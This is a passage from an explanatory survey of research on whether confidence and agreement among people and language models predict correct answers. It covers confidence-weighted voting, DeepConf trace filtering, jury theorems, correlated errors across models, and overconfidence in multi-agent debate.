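After rescaling, all students are equally confident on average, so nobody can win every trial by always sounding sure. Rescaled confidence shows only whether a student is more or less confident than usual. In this study, the unscaled confidences gave the same pattern of results. Rescaling suits pairs of similar ability. In an unequal pair, it would raise the weaker member's average confidence to match the stronger member's, which is one reason making confidence comparable across different language models takes more than rescaling.

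The more confident answer was right 69.9% of the time, against 67.8% for the better member of the pair, and it was more accurate than that member in 18 of the 19 pairs. With a third student, the most confident answer was right 71.9% of the time. The rule can help only when people disagree, which the members of a pair did on about 99 of the 256 trials, according to Koriat's supplementary data. The accuracy figures imply that the more confident member was right on about 56% of these.

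### Questions that mislead most people

Koriat repeated the test with other kinds of question. One study asked which of two European countries has the larger area or the larger population, with the countries paired at random. Three further sets deliberately included questions that most people get wrong. In these, students judged which of two irregular lines was longer, judged which of two shapes was larger, or answered general-knowledge questions with two options. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

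| Questions | Better member | Worse member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd target | 67.8 | 67.0 | 69.9 | 64.9 |
| Country areas | 78.4 | 77.9 | 81.4 | 74.9 |
| Country populations | 79.7 | 79.4 | 82.0 | 77.1 |
| **Most people right** | | | | |
| Lines | 81.6 | 80.6 | 85.0 | 77.1 |
| Shapes | 83.3 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 81.3 |
| General knowledge | 80.6 | 79.7 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
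| **Most people wrong** | | | | |
| Lines | 25.0 | 26.3 | 17.1 | 34.2 |
| Shapes | 28.1 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 29.7 |
| General knowledge | 23.1 | 22.7 | 19.2 | 26.5 |

The better member is the one with the higher overall score, who may still do worse on some of the questions. On questions that most people got wrong, the more confident answer was the worst choice and the less confident answer was the best. The loss from choosing the more confident answer was clear for the lines and shapes taken together, but for general knowledge it was small enough to be due to chance.

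In Koriat's example, when two people disagree, the more confident one is probably right if the question is whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but probably wrong if it is whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney. Koriat's explanation is that people in the same culture share a stock of clues about such questions. Each person recalls a few clues, picks the answer that most of them favour, and is more confident the more those clues agree. Confidence therefore reflects how many other people would give the same answer, and it is a good guide to the truth only when most of the shared clues favour the correct answer.

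As a made-up example, suppose 70% of the clues about Australia's capital favour Sydney. Each person recalls three at random, gives the answer most of them favour, and is more confident if all three agree. Then 78% of people answer Sydney, and 44% of those have three clues that agree. The other 22% answer Canberra, and only 12.5% of those have three clues that agree. If we take the more confident answer from two such people, breaking ties at random, we get Canberra only 16% of the time, down from 22% for one person. If 70% of the clues favour the right answer instead, the same rule raises accuracy from 78% to 84%. The real changes for general knowledge were of similar size.

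Whether the rule helps therefore depends on how many questions are misleading. For lines and shapes together, it gained 3.4 percentage points over the better member when most people were right and lost 6.7 when most were wrong. At those rates, it breaks even when about a third of the questions are misleading. Koriat says that someone who can't tell which kind of question they face will generally do better by taking the more confident answer, since most people are right about most questions in a representative set.

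Someone in that position could average the two people's probabilities instead, but with only two people and two options this leads to the same choice. If one person is 90% sure of Sydney and the other is 60% sure of Canberra, the average probability for Sydney is (90% + 40%) / 2 = 65%, so averaging still selects Sydney. It reduces the inflated confidence from 90% to 65% but doesn't prevent the wrong answer.

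In Koriat's *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), people judged lines or answered true-or-false geography questions alone, then discussed them in pairs and agreed on a joint answer. Discussion changed accuracy in the same direction as the maximum-confidence rule, and by more. It made pairs more accurate where individuals did better than chance and less accurate where they did worse. On the misleading questions, it also made people more confident in their wrong answers. Neither task lets one person prove the answer to another. Koriat cites a study by Trouche and colleagues (2014) of reasoning problems where such proof is possible. People in that study tended to adopt the right answer even if the person who had it was less confident.

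### Repeated samples of one model

Koriat also applied the rule to single people. Fifty students judged the same lines and shapes twice, a week apart, and Koriat took each student's more confident answer. On items that most people got right, this raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.5%, a smaller gain than from pairing two people. A student's two answers were usually the same (the correlation was 0.63, against 0.02 between members of a pair), so there were fewer disagreements to settle by confidence.

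Sampling a language model repeatedly is similar, except that a system can draw many samples instead of two. All of them come from the same model, so they share its tendency to be overconfident or underconfident, as well as its errors.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, developed a confidence-weighted vote for this case. The model first writes several reasoning traces, the step-by-step texts that lead to its answers. It then rates each trace in a short follow-up, which adds about 20 tokens to a trace of several hundred. If trace $i$ has confidence $c_i$, its vote gets the weight

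$$w_i=\frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{c_j/T}}$$

where $m$ is the number of traces. This way of turning scores into weights is called a softmax, and the temperature $T$ sets how much confidence counts. Like the exponent in Olvera and colleagues' rank-based weights, it moves the result between a majority vote, when $T$ is very large, and the maximum-confidence rule, when $T$ is close to zero.

Suppose three traces give one answer with confidences of 90%, 91% and 92%, and two give another with confidences of 97% and 98%. The first answer wins with 58% of the weight when $T=1$, but loses with 29% when $T=0.05$.

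A model that is too sure of everything can still gain from weighting, as long as it is surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones. In this example, lowering every confidence by 30 percentage points would leave the weights unchanged, because the common factor $e^{-0.3/T}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. If overconfidence squeezed all the confidences into half their range, halving $T$ would restore the original weights. The softmax can't correct for a model that is surer of the wrong answers, as people are about Sydney.

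Using the confidences directly as weights would lose much of this benefit. In the example, the first answer would win by 2.73 to 1.95, which is close to three votes to two. An untuned temperature can be worse. For confidence scores out of 100, setting $T$ to 1 makes each extra point multiply a trace's weight by 2.7, so the method behaves much like the maximum-confidence rule. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' experiments, this setting did worse than a majority vote, and the gap widened with more samples.

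### Discrimination within a question

Confidence-weighted voting needs confidence scores that separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Neither calibration nor the usual AUROC measures this. Taubenfeld and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. If it reports 95% confidence for every answer to an easy question and 5% for every answer to a hard one, it is perfectly calibrated and has a high AUROC over all questions. But all its answers to any one question have the same confidence, so the weighted vote is the same as a majority vote.

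Their alternative, within-question discrimination, uses only pairs of answers to the same question in which one is right and the other wrong. It is the share of these pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence:

$$\text{WQD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q}\;\sum_{a\in R_q^{+}}\;\sum_{b\in R_q^{-}}\mathbf{1}\big[c(a)>c(b)\big]$$

Here $R_q^{+}$ and $R_q^{-}$ are the right and wrong answers to question $q$, and $N$ is the total number of pairs. They tested nine open-weight models of 2 to 123 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, on four sets of mathematics and reasoning questions. Each model rated its traces in four ways:

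| Source of confidence | ECE after recalibration | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Average token probability of the response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of the token "1" when asked for 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The last column compares a weighted vote over ten samples with an equally accurate majority vote. With the best source of confidence, the majority vote needed 18.6 samples on average to match the weighted vote. Sources with better within-question discrimination saved more samples, but the best-calibrated source saved the fewest.

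A figure of 62.3% is not far above chance. With the same source of confidence, the maximum-confidence rule was 1.9% less accurate than a majority vote over five samples and 4.5% less accurate over ten (these are relative changes, not percentage points). With ten samples, it was about as accurate as a majority vote over 5.4. The weighted vote was 1.6% more accurate than the majority vote over five samples and 1.1% more accurate over ten. Using confidence only to break ties in the majority vote gave gains of 1.3% and 0.7%, so most of the weighted vote's gain with five samples came from breaking ties.

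These comparisons are clean because all the rules chose among the same traces. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested stated confidence and found a much larger effect, but under looser conditions. They sampled GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, 16 times on each question in eight classification tasks. Majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting votes by three verbal levels of confidence, from "uncertain" to "very confident", raised accuracy to 75.3%, while weighting them by a confidence score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%.

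The majority vote in that test used separate samples, drawn without asking the model to state its confidence, so some of the gain may come from the changed prompt. Zhang and colleagues call the test illustrative, but it fits their broader argument that finer scores can carry more information about which answer to prefer, even if the scores are badly calibrated. In their main experiments on 30 other models, stated confidence correlated only weakly with the probabilities the models assigned to their answers (0.135 on average). Models trained to follow instructions were more overconfident than their base versions.

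### Keeping only the surest traces

A system with access to token probabilities can score a trace without asking the model anything. DeepConf, the method in *Deep Think with Confidence*, begins with the confidence of each token. At position $i$, it takes the $k$ most likely next tokens, with probabilities $P_i(1)$ to $P_i(k)$, and computes

$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j)$$

Because of the minus sign, unlikely tokens raise the score. When the model strongly favours one token, the others have tiny probabilities and large negative logarithms, so the score is high. With three candidates, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give 3.08, while 34%, 33% and 33% give 1.10. DeepConf uses the score only to rank and weight traces. The score is not a probability of being right, so its calibration can't be checked until someone converts it into one.

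An average over a whole trace could hide one bad stretch of reasoning. DeepConf therefore also averages token confidence over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens, and scores the trace by its lowest window average, called the lowest group confidence. Other versions use the lowest tenth of the windows or the last 2,048 tokens. DeepConf then keeps either the top 10% or the top 90% of traces by score and weights their votes by confidence. With 512 traces, keeping 10% leaves about 51 traces in the vote.

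The researchers tested DeepConf on open-weight models of 8 to 120 billion parameters, mainly on competition mathematics. The best-known result comes from GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition. A single trace was right 91.8% of the time, and a majority vote over 512 traces was right 97.0% of the time. Keeping only the 10% of traces with the most confident endings raised accuracy to 99.9%.

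Other settings were less favourable. With lowest group confidence as the score, the researchers compared both filters with majority vote in 20 combinations of model and competition. Keeping the top 90% changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.7 percentage points. Keeping the top 10% raised accuracy in 12 combinations, by up to 9.4 points, and lowered it in the other eight, by up to 4.7. The average gain was 1.2 points. The researchers attribute the losses to problems on which the model was most confident in a wrong answer, as with Koriat's misleading questions. The largest loss they report came from scoring by average confidence over the whole trace. Keeping the top 10% by this score cut GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2025 HMMT competition from 92.9% to 80.3%.

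Almost all of DeepConf's gains and losses came from filtering, and weighting votes by confidence without filtering barely changed accuracy. Over 23 combinations, majority vote averaged 83.0%, as did votes weighted by average or lowest group confidence. DeepConf uses its confidence scores directly as weights, without a tuned softmax, so the weights may differ too little between traces to change the outcome of many votes.

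### Stopping traces early

DeepConf can also save computation by stopping weak traces before they finish. For each problem, it first completes 16 traces and sets a threshold at the score that the top 10% or 90% of them reach. It stops any later trace as soon as a window falls below that threshold. A trace's lowest window can only get lower as the trace continues, so the filter would have discarded the trace anyway. The system also stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the total weight, or at 512 traces. The table shows accuracy, with the share of tokens saved in brackets:

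| Model and competition | Majority vote | Keeping 90% | Keeping 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 86.7% (59%) | 92.5% (78%) |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 70.0% (24%) | 77.6% (64%) |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 93.3% (37%) | 92.4% (56%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0% (56%) | 97.9% (85%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0% (32%) | 92.0% (76%) |

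The 85% saving on AIME 2025 therefore came with 97.9% accuracy. The 99.9% accuracy came from a separate run that completed all 512 traces.

Much of DeepConf's token saving can come from stopping once the answers agree, rather than from using confidence. On AIME 2024 with Qwen3-32B, majority vote used 200 million tokens. Stopping weak traces under the 90% filter reduced this only to 194 million, while also stopping once the answers agreed reduced it to 88 million. With the 10% filter, the totals were 140 million and 66 million. A majority vote could also stop when its answers agree, so comparing DeepConf with a vote that always uses 512 traces overstates what confidence contributes.

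### Later tests of DeepConf

Three studies from 2026 tried DeepConf on smaller models and found little or no benefit. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and three benchmarks, with 300 test questions per benchmark and 128 traces per question. Keeping the most confident 90% of traces changed accuracy by at most one question, or a third of a percentage point, on any benchmark. Keeping only the top 10% lowered accuracy by one to two points on two sets of mathematics problems and by seven to eight points on multiple-choice science and mathematics questions.

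The filter left only about 13 of 128 voters, which Liu and colleagues suggest is why it did worse than in the original tests. They also trained a small network to predict whether a trace was correct from its sequence of token confidences. The network separated correct from incorrect traces better than DeepConf's scores did. But weighting votes by its output raised accuracy by less than one point over majority vote, so better scores for individual traces need not change which answer wins.

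On an even smaller model, one version of the filter clearly lowered accuracy. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) ran DeepConf on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using windows of 64 tokens because its solutions were short. On school mathematics problems with eight traces, majority vote was right 31.6% of the time. The best version of DeepConf reached 33.4%, but keeping the top 10% by average confidence gave about 26%. With eight traces, the top 10% is at most one trace, so that version amounts to the maximum-confidence rule. Making the model's sampling less random helped far more than any use of confidence, raising the plain majority vote to 41.3%.

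Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, questions what the DeepConf score measures. Models tend to write longer traces when they go wrong, and a longer trace has more windows, any of which could be the lowest. The lowest group confidence could therefore predict errors just because it falls with length. Mallappa sampled 16 traces per problem from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Liu and colleagues used, on 200 competition problems and 300 school problems, and measured AUROC within each problem:

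| Score | Competition problems | School problems |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortness of the trace | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest group confidence, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the confidence score did no better than chance. To check why length mattered, Mallappa followed individual traces on the competition problems as they grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. The traces' lowest group confidence fell by 0.74. The drop was only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the token confidences within each trace, which keeps the same values but breaks up long stretches of low confidence. Token confidence drifts slowly, so a longer trace is more likely to include one of these stretches.

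Early stopping did no better. On the competition problems, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy with half the full compute, against 88.4% for the best rule that stopped traces by confidence. On the school problems, the results were too close to show which method was better.

Mallappa's results don't show that DeepConf fails on the larger models and harder problems of the original tests. Many of the traces were shorter than one window, so their lowest group confidence was just the average over the whole trace. On the competition problems, even a perfect selection rule could have added only half a percentage point, because majority vote already solved 92.0% of them and at least one of the 16 traces was right on 92.5%. On the school problems, a perfect rule could have added seven points, raising the score from 91.0% to 98.0%, but no confidence score consistently improved the vote across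 the different shares of traces that Mallappa kept.

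## How much confidence does agreement among agents justify?

The winning answer's share of the votes can be too high when a system reports it as confidence, as it was for Olvera and colleagues' audio models. How much confidence a vote justifies depends on how accurate the agents are and how often they make the same mistakes. The simplest case is agents that do not communicate, since discussion can produce agreement by itself.

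### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Suppose a question has two options, and each voter independently has the same chance $p$ of choosing the right one. If $p$ is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority decision, and this probability approaches 100% as the group grows. If $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the majority worse. For an odd number $N$ of voters, the majority is right with probability

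$$\sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{k}p^k(1-p)^{N-k}$$

Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time reach the right majority decision 68% of the time.

The confidence that a particular vote deserves depends on its margin. Suppose the two options are equally likely beforehand and the agents are equally accurate whichever is right. Each vote for an option then multiplies the odds in its favour by $p/(1-p)$, and each vote against divides them by the same number. For agents with 60% accuracy this number is 1.5, so a unanimous vote of five gives odds of 1.5⁵, or 7.6 to 1:

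| Vote | How often it occurs | Vote share | Confidence it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 to 1 | 34% | 80% | 77% |
| 5 to 0 | 9% | 100% | 88% |

In this example, the vote share is too high only when the agents nearly all agree. With more agents, it can be far too low. If 100 independent agents, each 60% accurate, split 60 to 40, the 20-vote margin gives odds of more than 3,000 to 1 that the majority is right.

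### When agents share their errors

Now suppose the five agents always make the same mistakes, as identical copies of a model would if their outputs had no randomness. Every vote is unanimous, but the answer is right only 60% of the time. Treating the vote share as confidence would overstate the system's accuracy by 40 percentage points.

Even a much weaker tendency to share errors makes agreement less reliable. Suppose the agents are right 70% of the time on three quarters of the questions, but only 30% of the time on the rest, which mislead them as some of Koriat's questions misled people. Their average accuracy is still 60%. A majority of five is right 67% of the time, almost as often as before, but a unanimous vote is right only 74% of the time instead of 88%. However many agents vote, the majority can't be right more than 75% of the time.

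Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the jury theorem's assumptions of independence and competence are in tension. In one example, agents err independently on any one question but do worse than chance on misleading questions. Across all questions they do better than chance, but their errors are no longer independent. They conclude that larger groups are more reliable, but that the theorem's prediction that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises.

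A common way to measure the loss comes from survey statistics. If $r$ is the average correlation between two agents' errors, the effective number of independent agents is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose average error rate would vary as much from question to question as the average for the $N$ actual agents. If $r$ is the correlation between agents' errors, the effective number equals $N$ when $r$ is zero and 1 when $r$ is one. As $N$ grows, it approaches $1/r$, so when errors correlate at 0.5 it never exceeds two, however many agents there are.

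The effective number does not determine how much confidence a vote deserves. In the example with misleading questions, $r$ is 0.125 and the five agents are equivalent to 3.3 independent ones. A unanimous vote of 3.3 independent agents would deserve 79% confidence, but a unanimous vote of these five deserves 74%.

### Copies of one model

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the effective number for agents that all ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Ten agents bet on questions with one right and one wrong option, taken from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Each agent started with $100 and carried its wealth through 50 questions. On each question, the agents traded in random order for three rounds. An agent saw the current price of each option, which serves as its market probability,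 then stated an answer and a confidence. If its confidence $c$ exceeded the answer's price $p$, it bet a fraction $c-p$ of its wealth, up to 95%.

The ten agents in the market had errors that correlated at 0.70, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent (70.2%). Markets of 5 to 40 agents did about equally well, and their effective number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.41 and 1.48. Begin and colleagues also state that 1,000 such agents would be equivalent to about 1.4, but this figure is extrapolated from the formula for the effective number, which approaches 1/0.70, or 1.43, as more agents are added.

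The agents could have influenced one another because they saw the market price. But when Begin and colleagues ran the agents separately, the Llama agents' errors still correlated at 0.59, and the average error correlation for copies of four small models, including Llama, was 0.68. The choice of questions may have raised these figures, since models can learn the same misconceptions from their training data.

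Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kind of answer that people or other judges prefer. They argue that it concentrates a model's output on a few favoured answers, so separate runs make the same mistakes more often. They compared models before and after one form of it, direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones:

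| Model | Error correlation before DPO | After DPO | Accuracy before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Llama 3 result is the least informative, because that model was barely better than guessing before DPO, and random guesses don't correlate. The larger Tulu model became much more accurate but also more repetitive, so preference training can make each answer better while making extra copies less useful.

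Errors were less correlated between different models (0.40) than between copies of the same model (0.68), so mixing models raises the effective number of independent agents in a group of ten from 1.4 to 2.2. Giving ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, also lowered the correlation, from 0.60 to 0.44, without reducing accuracy.

In a larger study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models of 2025, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. Although the larger model's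 samples agreed more often, the two models were about equally accurate over all the questions. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy for every model and benchmark, but the relation was weak.

### A jury of different models

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, obtained better results from agreement between different models. One model, Qwen3-235B, wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem. Self-consistency chose the most frequent answer among the twelve. For cross-model consensus, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem once, without seeing the candidates or one another's work. The system then chose the candidate whose answer most of these three had reached, and broke ties by how often the answer occurred among the twelve. The last column gives the share of problems for which at least one candidate was right, the most that any selection rule could achieve:

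| Benchmark | Self-consistency | Cross-model consensus | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
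| GPQA (science) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

Liu also tried a maximum-confidence rule, in which Qwen3-235B scored its own candidates from 0 to 10 and the system chose the one with the highest score. The rule did worse than self-consistency on five benchmarks and about equally well on the other two.

The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to six of the 30 problems, and some of it comes from adding stronger models. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 63.3% by self-consistency alone, with twelve candidates of its own. To account for this, Liu also compared panels of two to four different models with the same number of samples from one model, averaged over the same four models. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points.

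### Why wrong answers need to differ

Error correlation alone doesn't explain why Liu's panel did well. The correlation between errors was 0.47 for different models and 0.68 for samples of one model. Four different models are therefore equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones by the formula for the effective number, and four samples of the same model to 1.3. But error correlation counts two agents as failing together even if they give different wrong answers, which don't support each other in a vote.

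Liu therefore uses three numbers to predict how well a panel of $M$ models will do: their average accuracy $a$, the correlation of their errors $r$, and the chance $s$ that a wrong answer is the most popular wrong answer. In this model, the chance of answering correctly varies between questions according to a beta distribution, with mean $a$ and a spread that produces the correlation $r$. On any one question, the models err independently. If $C$ models are right and $A$ models give the popular wrong answer, the consensus is right with probability

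$$P(\text{right})=\sum_{c=1}^{M}P(C=c)\,P(A\le c\mid C=c)$$

Here $C$ follows a beta-binomial distribution, and $A$ follows a binomial distribution with $M-c$ trials and probability $s$. The chance that every model gives the same wrong answer is

$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac{1}{r}-1$$

Liu calls this the shared-error floor. A rule based only on agreement can't detect these errors, though the "surprisingly popular" method is designed to, by also asking agents what the others will answer.

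Four models with 60% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.5 are all right on 37% of questions and all wrong on 19%. If there are only two options, wrong models always agree, so $s$ is 1 and a unanimous answer is right 66% of the time. If half of the wrong answers are one popular answer and the rest all differ, all four models give the same wrong answer on only 1.2% of questions. A unanimous answer is then right 97% of the time, even though accuracy and error correlation are the same.

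On the seven benchmarks, Liu's predictions for a four-model panel missed its actual accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average. These predictions allow for several popular wrong answers instead of one. The largest misses were on the AIME problems, where the formula predicted 76% and 53% but the panel scored 70% and 43%. The formula counts ties as right, which may be one reason its predictions were too high. It isn't fitted to the panel's results, but measuring its three inputs takes a few hundred questions with known answers.

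The same panel shows how much the value of a unanimous vote can vary:

| Benchmark | Panel unanimous | Right when unanimous | Unanimous but wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench | 53% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| MATH-500 | 85% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GSM8K | 94% | 98.5% | 1.4% |
| GPQA | 13% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

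The two perfect scores come from only 16 problems in total. The GPQA figure comes from 26 questions, of which the panel got six wrong. Liu inspected those six and found that two were right answers that the grader had rejected because of their format. In the other four, the models shared a convention or assumption. For example, all four models gave an energy per mole where the reference answer gave it per gram.

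Liu's favourable result therefore requires models whose wrong answers mostly differ, which is more likely when a problem has many possible answers and the models share few misconceptions about it. It also requires models of roughly similar strength. Liu notes that when one model is much better than the rest, a vote does no better than using that model alone.

### Do models from different companies err differently?

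Models from different companies may still give the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 open models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

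Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been above 99.9%. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.9. The panel was no more accurate than its best member. Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

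A panel can be useful even when its effective number of independent judges is low. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check labels for online shopping. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent judges, but it still outperformed each individual judge.

Models' errors are even more correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.77 on average, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Using different models can't remove all of this correlation, because when an unlikely event happens, every reasonable forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

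### Do stronger models err more alike?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after adjusting for shared developers and, where known, shared architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They compared only models from different developers and adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

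More recent models fit the pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Five small open-weight models averaged 66% accuracy, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.20. Some of the difference may come from the test. Any mistakes in the reference answers would make all the models appear wrong on the same questions, and would account for a larger share of the strongest models' errors because those models make few. Adjusting for which questions were hard for the strongest models lowered the average correlation among six of them from 0.47 to 0.28.

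Hossain and colleagues also tested whether preference training makes different models err alike. They trained three small models with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The average error correlation was 0.174 before training, 0.168 after DPO and 0.153 after GRPO. These results are compatible with those of Begin and colleagues, who measured copies of one model, because preference training could make a model repeat its own mistakes without making it share those of other models. The GRPO training ran for only 100 steps on about 200 examples, so its result may be weak evidence about the much longer training of commercial models.

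Strong and weak models made largely different mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding the five small models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A majority vote among just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%.

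## What does debate do to agents' confidence?

Independent agents agree when they are right or when they share errors. In multi-agent debate, agents can also agree because they have read one another's answers, and reading them can change an agent's confidence as well as its answer. If debate raises confidence more than accuracy, a rule that then selects answers by confidence will use inflated confidence scores, and a rule that reports the winner's vote share as confidence will too.

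### The standard protocol

*Debate or Vote* describes and tests the usual version of debate, in which the agents are copies of one model. The agents first answer independently. In each later round, every agent receives the question, its own latest response and the latest responses of the others, and is told to use them as advice and give a revised answer. All agents revise at the same time, so none sees another's revision until the next round. The final vote comes after a fixed number of rounds, often two to five.

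In some versions of debate, each agent sees only some of the other responses, or a central agent reads all the responses and writes the revised answer. Other versions stop as soon as the agents agree, or show each agent the others' stated confidence.

Debate can also mean a contest between two agents that defend opposite sides. Such contests are useful for detecting overconfidence because the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%.

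### Debaters that both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates on six policy motions. The ten models, from 2024 and early 2025, included OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each side wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one privately bet from 0 to 100 that it would win. The two sides wrote at the same time in each round, so each had seen only its opponent's speeches from earlier rounds.

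Exactly one side wins each debate, so half of all debaters win, whichever side the judges choose, and the bets of calibrated debaters must average 50% over many debates. In a single debate, two debaters with different information could still both reasonably put their chances above 50%. In these 60 debates, the average bet was 72.9% after the openings and 83.3% after the final speeches.

Prasad and Nguyen then had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable. In one version the prompt also stated that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in another both sides could see the bets. The last column gives the share of debates that ended with both sides above 75%:

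| Debaters | Opening | Rebuttal | Final speech | Both above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, with the 50% chance stated | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies, with visible bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Telling the models their odds of winning removed their initial overconfidence on average, though individual models varied (Gemini 2.0 Flash opened at 36% and GPT-4o mini at 57%). Their bets still rose by seven points during the debate, although neither copy could have had an advantage. In a further test, asking models to consider how their opponent might win limited the rise to three points.

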